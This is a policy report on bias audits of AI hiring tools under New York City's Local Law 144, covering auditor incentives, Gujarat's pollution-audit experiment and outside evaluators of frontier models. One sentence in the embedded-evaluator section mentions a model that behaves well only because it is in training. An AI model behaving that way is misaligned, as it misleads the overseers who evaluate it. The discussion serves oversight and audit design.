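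Auditors could easily narrow the bounds by publishing the selection rate of the unknown group, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. In the example, if all 200 people in that group were women, knowing that the tool selected 40 of them raises the lower bound from 0.60 to 0.73. An employer should also want to know why the tool selected 20% of the people who withheld their sex, against 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The reason could be innocent, since people who skip the demographic questions may also leave other parts of the form blank.

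### How pooling hides one employer

Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. They also found it hard to tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that posted the report.

This matters because employers use the same software differently. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine select 50 men and 50 women each. The tenth sets a cut-off that 50 men but only 25 women pass, so its own ratio is 0.5. Together, the ten select 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.95. All ten can publish the pooled ratio, including the tenth, which has met its duty by contributing its records. Gerchick and Akselrod, writing for the ACLU about the first audits under the law, warned that pooling could mask "stark disparities" in this way.

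Pooling also mixes jobs, and in 62% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Data from a hiring service run by the city of Barcelona show that mixing jobs can conceal a disparity. The service's analysts search for candidates on a vendor's platform and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs the ratio for women at the shortlisting stage was 0.786. These results carry the uncertainty described above, because 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender.

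There is still good reason to allow pooling, because a small employer may see only a handful of applicants from some groups each year, and an employer new to the tool has no records at all. Pooled data can show whether a tool tends to disadvantage a group across many workplaces, which no single employer could find out alone. The problem with pooling would mostly disappear if each employer published its own counts, however small, beside the pooled ones.

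### Test data that tests nothing

In at least one audit that used test data, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will give ratios near 1 for any tool if the sample is large enough, because they have nothing to do with the tool. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. One vendor's audit, based entirely on test data, came with a dashboard that marked results green, yellow or red, and all the results were green.

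These are the worst cases, and test data can be much better. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions about people, uses invented profiles with names that suggest a particular race or sex. The tester changes only the name and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the name alone caused the change, which historical data can rarely show. But the method can't predict the impact ratio among an employer's real applicants, who differ in more than their names. *AgentFairBench* describes itself as a screen to run before deployment rather than a compliance audit. New York's rules would allow this kind of test or the random numbers, provided the employer had too little historical data and described what the auditor did.

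Even a large and apparently realistic dataset can be hard to interpret. ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026) reports an internal test of a tool that rates how well résumés match a job. ADP says the New York law does not cover the tool if employers use it as intended, and plans an independent audit after a pilot. The test used more than 48,000 résumés, and every ratio was between 0.94 and 1.00. ADP lists no one as being of unknown race, which would be remarkable for real applicants, and does not explain where the racial labels came from. The table by race also covers 1,065 fewer people than the table by sex. It has no rows for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders or people of two or more races, who may account for some of the difference.

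### Choosing data until the number looks good

An employer or vendor that can choose the period, region, pool and type of data can try several combinations and publish the most favorable result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this kind of selection "discrimination-hacking", after "p-hacking", in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. It can happen in good faith, because someone who picks the fairest-looking of several models may believe that it is the fairest.

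The researchers used mortgage data from Boston to train four types of model to decide applications while keeping the gap between men's and women's approval rates small. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. One type, logistic regression, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points against 9 to 11 for the others. Yet in one of the ten splits its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that split could have presented its least fair model as its fairest. In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on data from the county that contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

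The same thing can happen with a single hiring tool whose model doesn't change. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.7, and assesses 100 of each every quarter. By chance alone, the ratio will be 0.8 or higher in about a fifth of quarters. An employer that can choose from four quarters will have at least one that reaches 0.8 about 60% of the time. Real changes over time give the employer more room to choose. In the Barcelona data, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the choice of years would have changed the conclusion.

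Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of discrimination-hacking but don't accuse any New York employer of it. They found wide variation in how employers chose their data. They located 2024 successors to 13 of the 2023 reports. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, while others used newer data, sometimes combined with older data. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final table can't tell whether an employer chose the data to get a better result. New York sets no failing ratio, so an employer wouldn't need to manipulate the figure to comply with the law, but it might be tempted to because applicants, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can apply the four-fifths rule themselves.

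The most direct remedy is to set the sample and the analysis in advance. Black and colleagues suggest that companies register their plans before testing, as many social scientists do, and keep a record of every analysis they run. They acknowledge that registration is weaker when the data already exist, because the company may have looked at them first. An employer using a hiring tool could avoid this problem fairly simply by committing, at the start of the year, to an audit of everyone who applies for named jobs in the next 12 months, at the cut-off it actually uses. It could depart from the plan if it disclosed the change.

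Auditors could also publish the result of every reasonable choice. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a "multiverse analysis", which recalculates the fairness metric under many combinations of plausible decisions. If the ratio stays between 0.88 and 0.93 throughout, the choice of data hardly matters, but if it ranges from 0.6 to 1.1, any single figure is not very reliable.

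*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows why the reader needs this range. In simulated audits of models trained on US census survey data, the audit recommended the best of five training methods. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels during training changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and a slightly different sample changed it in 54%, so without the rerun, a reader would have blamed the missing labels for changes that also happen with complete labels. The simulation kept the complete labels for measuring the results, so it doesn't show that missing labels are harmless in an audit like New York's.

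Black and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could test models on a dataset that companies never see. This would prevent a company from choosing its own test. However, developers can gradually adapt even to a hidden dataset, so the regulator would have to replace it regularly. This approach would need more technical staff and closer access to the tools than New York's law provides for.

### Applicants who decline, and whether to guess

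Missing data are not always the employer's fault, because applicants may lawfully decline to state their race or sex, and some fear that the answer will count against them. A law that punished employers for incomplete records would encourage them to press people for answers. The finding that 83% of audits had missing data therefore does not show that anyone broke the rules. But Tomar notes that data also go missing because organisations never collected them or kept inconsistent records, and employers can address both problems. Whatever the reason for the gap, the published ratio is just as uncertain.

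One possible remedy is imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates. An analyst might infer sex from a first name, or race from a surname and postcode. Researchers who audit online platforms from outside often have to work this way. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) notes that many platforms choose not to collect such information, and that only a few US states have public voter records that include race.

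In New York, the department's later guidance bars imputed and inferred demographic data from bias audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that this holds even if the hiring tool itself infers race or sex. The auditor therefore had to leave out an applicant whose race was only inferred, even if the tool used that inference. The position was less clear while the rules were being developed. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* allowed inferred demographics if the auditor identified and justified the method, and a public question session suggested that inference might be acceptable in test data.

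The city's caution is understandable, because wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 50% of 1,000 men and 35% of 1,000 women, so the true ratio is 0.70. If the analyst mislabels a random 20% of each group, the group labelled as women contains 800 women and 200 men, and its selection rate is 38%. The rate for the group labelled as men is 47%. The ratio is now 0.81, so a tool well below the four-fifths line appears to be above it. Random errors narrow the gap between groups in this way. Real errors are seldom random, and they can push the ratio either way. A surname, for example, is a poor guide to race for many people who have married or been adopted. There is also an objection in principle to assigning a race to someone who has declined to give one.

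A complete ban on imputation still seems too strict. An auditor could publish an imputed ratio alongside the self-reported ratio and the bounds, after testing the method on applicants who did state their race or sex. The test would be imperfect, since people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, but without an imputed ratio readers have only a ratio that ignores the missing applicants and bounds too wide to use.

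Having fewer gaps in the demographic data would be better still. Meta and LinkedIn have asked users to volunteer demographic details for their fairness work. Employers could ask applicants to volunteer similar details in a survey separate from the application, with the answers going straight to the auditor so that recruiters don't see them.

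## Who chooses, qualifies and pays the auditor

The auditor makes many of the choices described so far, such as which months of data to use or whether to pool employers. Because the employer or the vendor hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please that client. Suppose a yearly audit earns 20,000 dollars, and the client will return for four more years only if it likes the report. A favorable report is then worth 80,000 dollars in future fees. If exposure as a lenient auditor would cost 400,000 dollars in penalties and lost business, the auditor can expect to make money by being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

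In financial auditing, a second accountant can apply the same rules to the same records and show that the first one was wrong. Without an agreed audit criterion, a lenient auditor can defend almost any report as a reasonable judgement, so the chance of exposure is close to zero. Even if every auditor is honest, some may be stricter than others, and if companies rehire the ones whose reports they like, the strict ones will gradually run out of clients.

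### What New York means by an independent auditor

Local Law 144 requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" (quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since auditors couldn't otherwise be paid.

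The rules let the employer choose the auditor, negotiate the price and hire the same firm again the next year. They require no qualifications. They also seem to allow consulting work afterwards, because the limits on employment and financial interests apply during the audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners (16 in the preprint) about this system between July 2023 and January 2024. They found little agreement about what an auditor is. Some interviewees calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others got companies ready for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that another firm had audited properly, and several combined these roles. Two rejected the title of auditor because they advised clients, which they thought an independent auditor shouldn't do. Another saw no conflict between advising and auditing.

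The two who rejected the title said that broader consulting on responsible AI earned them more than an audit, which may happen once or once a year. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the Enron scandal, bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services. Some employers had another of their own departments do the early audits and called it independent, which the city's rule on employment appears to exclude.

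There is a reasonable argument for auditors working more closely with their clients. One interviewee had to help clients with their record-keeping before a decent audit was possible. An auditor who visits once and accepts whatever spreadsheet the client offers is independent but may not learn much.

The interviewees based their claims to competence on different backgrounds, including social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Without an official standard for the work, one organisation followed the IAASB's general assurance standard and draft criteria from another organisation in the study. Similarly, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* took its criteria for the New York audit partly from the law and partly from its authors' own experience of testing and assessing algorithms. A standard might emerge from practice in this way,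 but this also means that firms selling audits help to decide what a good audit is.

Auditors depended heavily on vendors for data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may cite trade secrets or a non-disclosure agreement. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the records. Another found some clients "frugal" with data until early results suggested a problem. Auditors also said that guessing race or sex from names continued despite the city's ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

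The interviewee who had pushed the vendor said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Nine interviewees said they had to address the four-fifths rule to meet their clients' needs, although they considered it flawed and the law doesn't mention it. Clients seem to want a passing grade even though the city hasn't defined one.

These are auditors' accounts of their own work, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. The interviews show that auditors had an opportunity and a motive to be lenient, but not how often they were. To find that out, a researcher needs a second, trustworthy measurement of whatever the auditor examined.

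### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used such a measurement. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

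The rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. The low price suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

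Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same place in the factory and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not which readings they would cover.
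- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced re-checks at factories in the ordinary system. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

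The reform removed most false reports of compliance. The table covers all the pollutants in the study, with percentages calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to re-checks | Within the limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They too reported more violations at factories in the reformed system, where someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the result.

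Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the reformed factories were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average) lower than at the others. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

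Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a fixed fee and no re-checks could take the fee without visiting the factory, and an auditor who faces re-checks but relies on the factory for next year's contract still gains from a reputation for leniency.

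### Without an instrument to check the auditor

The Gujarat design depends on checking the auditor's reading against a second one. Two engineers using the same equipment at the same chimney should get about the same number, and if they don't, the regulator has grounds to blame the auditor.

New York's bias audit comes reasonably close to this. A second auditor could take the same employer's records, recalculate the ratios and look for missing months or a wrong denominator. If the city had re-checked a fifth of audits without warning, it would probably have caught many of the impossible ratios above 1 that Gerchick and colleagues found. But Gujarat's pollution limit gave the regulator a reason to act on an honestly reported reading, whereas an honestly reported impact ratio of 0.3 breaks no rule in Local Law 144.

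There may be no equivalent of a second reading to check a judgement that an AI model is safe enough to release. A regulator could hire another evaluator and pay auditors bonuses for agreement, but that would reward them for matching the other evaluator, even when both are wrong. If nine auditors in ten are too lenient, a strict auditor who is right will disagree with most re-checks, be paid the lowest rate, and learn to report what the others would have reported.

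Part of a frontier audit can still follow the Gujarat model. A second auditor can check the records to see whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the date it gave and with the number of attempts it reported. The judgement about what the results mean is much harder to re-check.

### Changing the auditor's incentives

Bans on financial ties, like New York's, are the usual first step. They exclude auditors who own shares in the client or helped build the product, but auditors can still hope to earn a fee from the same client next year. A stricter ban could also cover consulting for the client, as Sarbanes-Oxley partly does. Judging by the interviews, some AI auditors would then lose their best-paid work, so audits would probably become more expensive. The benefit to the public may justify the increase, although small employers would notice it.

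If the fee doesn't depend on the result, a client can't withhold payment because a report is unwelcome. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment upfront. The auditor still has a financial reason to please the client, who can take the next contract elsewhere.

Compulsory rotation addresses that directly. In the example at the start, a three-year limit would cut the future fees at stake from 80,000 dollars to 40,000, and leniency would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favor of compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. With rotation, each new auditor has to learn the client's systems from scratch, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. An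 auditor who must leave one client can also still use a reputation for leniency to win another.

If a regulator assigns the auditor, the client can't shop for a lenient one. This is probably the strongest of these remedies, but it requires a supply of roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. New York could perhaps manage it for hiring tools, because calculating an impact ratio takes no rare skill, though some of those interviewed by Groves and colleagues doubted that the city department was equipped even to enforce the law. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and choosing at random among three would not add much. An official who assigns auditors may also have favorites or come under industry pressure.

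Pooled funding usually goes with assigning auditors to companies. Companies pay a levy into a fund, which pays the auditor regardless of the findings. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money themselves, so it doesn't show whether an industry would accept such a levy. It does suggest that the size of the auditor's fee matters, because the market price had fallen below the cost of doing the work. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. A frontier AI audit that needs weeks of specialist work would cost far more, and nobody can put a comparable figure on the benefits.

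### Registers, licences and standards for auditors

Several lawmakers have instead tried to control who can be an auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a public register. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them, and members of the public could report misconduct. A register is cheap, and it would help a regulator notice if one firm produced a large share of faulty reports. But enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and a list can make everyone on it look officially approved.

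The first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from the same year, would have had California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries, giving them a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. The bill later shifted to working groups on standards. This is less ambitious, but it addresses the lack of an agreed standard to audit against, which licensing auditors cannot fix.

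Virginia considered a similar approach. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) concerned a framework for the state's information technology agency to license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems or their developers. The law that passed, included in *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The commission must consider "the availability of identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk", and its report was due by November 1, 2026.

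FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) dates the governor's approval to April 8, 2026. Fathom (2026), an organisation that supports the idea, called the legislation "landmark" and reported votes of 84–14 and 40–0. The legislators did at least ask whether anything could be measured before creating a profession to do the measuring. But a study is easier to agree on than a licence, so the votes are weak evidence of support for licensing.

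The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify companies against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That standard describes an AI management system, which consists of a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Auditors therefore have a written criterion that they can disagree about productively. But the criterion concerns the organisation, and a company with an excellent procedure for reviewing risks can still release a dangerous model if the people following the procedure misjudge the risk.

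Groves and colleagues suggest a body like the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial auditors, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates the auditors and fines them. Such a body can discipline an auditor who invents data or hides a conflict of interest. It would need a standard for judgements before it could discipline an auditor for a lenient one. That standard would also be hard to keep current, because frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

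### Regulatory markets and the easy licensee

The most developed case for private licensees comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In their 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets", the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators and requires each AI company to hire one. The regulators design their own rules and tests and compete for clients. The government supervises the regulators instead of the AI companies, and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

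The proposal responds to a weakness of government, which often has too few technical staff and writes rules too slowly. Private regulators could pay engineers market salaries and try different methods. Companies would have a reason to choose a regulator that achieved the required outcome with less paperwork. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has a related aim, which Fortune (2026) describes as creating a market for independent verification.

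Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator. Credit ratings offer some evidence for this worry, because bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent such a race. Supervision works best when harms are frequent enough to count. If private regulators oversaw delivery robots, a government could compare injuries per million trips and remove the worst licensee within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose a strict regulator's client has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's client has a 2% chance. After five years, the first client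 has a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the second has a 90% chance. The government would usually see two licensees with clean records, one of them cheaper and more popular with the industry. It would have to judge them by their methods, which requires the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor can be independent and still have little access to the company it audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. As part of this plan, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the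 supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic already published long reports on its models, but Dario Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Testing a model from outside can show that it is able to do something dangerous, but judging the whole system takes more information. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC article, Ziegler said that an evaluator may also need the model's instructions, its tools and permissions, the safety controls around it and logs of what it tried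 to do. A company can't simply publish all this because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. Evaluators also have to know how tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is in training.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This addresses the most obvious financial tie, but an evaluator who takes no money still depends on the company for access and may want to keep it.

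SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but a company can withdraw a promise more easily than it can escape a legal duty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race.

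Social ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked together. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool. Disclosing these ties helps, and so would using several evaluators with different backgrounds.

Amodei's evaluators can investigate and report but lack bank examiners' power to give orders, which is a more serious objection to the comparison with banking. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. Hill thinks the evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if a company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their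 conclusions. Ziegler agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can force the company to make an informed decision. Hill added that even with their powers, bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics have often accused them of getting too close to the banks.

METR's first reports under the new arrangement appeared in November 2026, and they give some support to both sides. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding that an evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

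The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

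These terms are better than silent redaction. Company auditors don't publish their clients' invoices either, but readers of company accounts can rely on shared rules and know that another accountant could apply them. Readers of METR's assessment have no such rules and can't see most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

A law could remove some of this dependence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a principle of future legislation, alongside testing and auditing. Such a law could have a regulator choose the evaluators, forbid the company to cancel their access, and require that the regulator receive the unredacted report even if the public can't. Legislators would still have to decide what the evaluators should measure. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and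 that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it, even though they had all seen it.

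## Who was covered, what was published and what the city enforced

Employers in New York still largely decide whether to have their software audited, even though the city has an audit law. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers the software it uses.

### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in screening people for a job or promotion. It exempts tools such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets but doesn't define "substantially assist".

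The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection supplied a definition in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the output alone, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Suppose an employer combines a software score, an interview and a written test. The software needs an audit if the three count for 40%, 30% and 30% of the decision, but not if they count for 33%, 34% and 33%. With the second set of weights, the software could still largely determine how candidates rank, because interviewers may give nearly everyone the same mark while the software's scores vary widely.

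Many employers probably never set weights. A recruiter may read the score and the résumé together and form an impression, and nobody could later show which counted for more.

The department's other definitions exclude more tools. The law covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and how much each one matters, so a points system that a recruiter wrote by hand falls outside it. So does software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. The job generally has to be tied to an office in the city. Vendors have no duty under the law, even if hundreds of employers use their tool.

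The department revised these definitions twice before it adopted them. It first changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", then widened the range of techniques that count. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape the final definitions.

### The employer's options

No rule requires an employer to register its hiring software or explain why it considers the software exempt. An employer that uses a scoring tool therefore has several options, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one it has chosen.

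An employer can treat its tool as advisory and do nothing further. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues wrote to employers to ask about the law, and 23 of the 26 that replied said it didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, but others may have misread the law, since several employers stated on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That is not enough to exempt them, because the law covers a tool that carries more weight than any other factor, even if a person makes the final decision.

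An employer can also reduce the tool's weight until it really is advisory. This may help applicants if recruiters then look more carefully at people the software would have rejected. But an employer could also change its written policy while recruiters keep relying on the tool as much as before.

An employer that accepts that the law applies can commission an audit and publish the summary. It can also keep the audit private, which breaks the law if the employer continues to use the tool. Several auditors told researchers that they had clients who did this. The employer can also stop using the tool in New York. One company that replied to the survey used automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in the city.

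The same applicant could therefore meet the same software at two employers and find an audit at only one of them.

### The first count of audits and notices

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure what employers had published. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and also checked its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes, which produced two more audit reports.

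| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both audit results and a notice. The notice is a separate requirement. At least ten business days before using an automated tool, an employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

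The sample was not typical of New York employers. Most of the companies had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers also included employers from a pilot study in which they had already found 14 employers' audit reports, which probably raised the count. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see any notices that employers sent by email or post, which the rules allow.

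Later searches found more reports, but still from few employers. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not meet the city's definition. They found no audit that dealt only with promotions, which the law also covers. Wright and colleagues found no audits from employment agencies.

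### Null compliance

When an employer hasn't published an audit, the public can't tell whether it broke the law, because it can't tell whether the employer had a duty to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". Because of it, the table doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law.

Outsiders cannot tell why an employer's report is missing. The employer may have done nothing wrong, because it uses no automated tool or uses one in a way that the definition excludes. In other cases it has probably broken the law, for example because it did not know about the law, wrongly decided that it was exempt, used a tool while waiting for an auditor, or hid a bad result. It may also have posted the report where nobody can find it.

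Researchers therefore know how many employers published an audit but not how many were required to, so they can't calculate the compliance rate. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 published an audit. It's possible that only those 14 used a covered tool, in which case every employer that had to publish an audit did so. It's also possible that 140 used one, in which case nine in ten broke the law.

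Even the numerator is uncertain, because some employers publish audits that the law may not require. One posted its report with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered. Employers might publish such audits to be safe, or because a good audit is useful advertising. The published reports therefore represent an unknown share of the tools the law covers, plus an unknown number of other tools.

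An applicant can't resolve this, and an official would have to ask the employer how it makes decisions. The department could ask for the scoring instructions, interview recruiters and watch them use the tool.

### How employers published the results

Before they use the tool, employers must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of their website in a "clear and conspicuous manner", or link to a site that has it. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date the employer began using the tool, and the counts, rates and ratios for each group. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The auditor's full report can remain private.

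The students found summaries in website footers, in FAQs and behind drop-down menus. When they couldn't find an audit report, they had clicked through an average of 19 pages. They often confused the audits with privacy notices, diversity statements or reports on pay. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were.

The city keeps no central archive of the audits and prescribes no format for them. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who hadn't saved the previous year's figures lost access to them. When Gerchick and colleagues noticed this, they began making permanent copies.

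Required information was often missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the rules require it. Wright and colleagues read one report, by Holistic AI for the company Lendlease, that gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. An official could spot gaps like these without expertise in AI.

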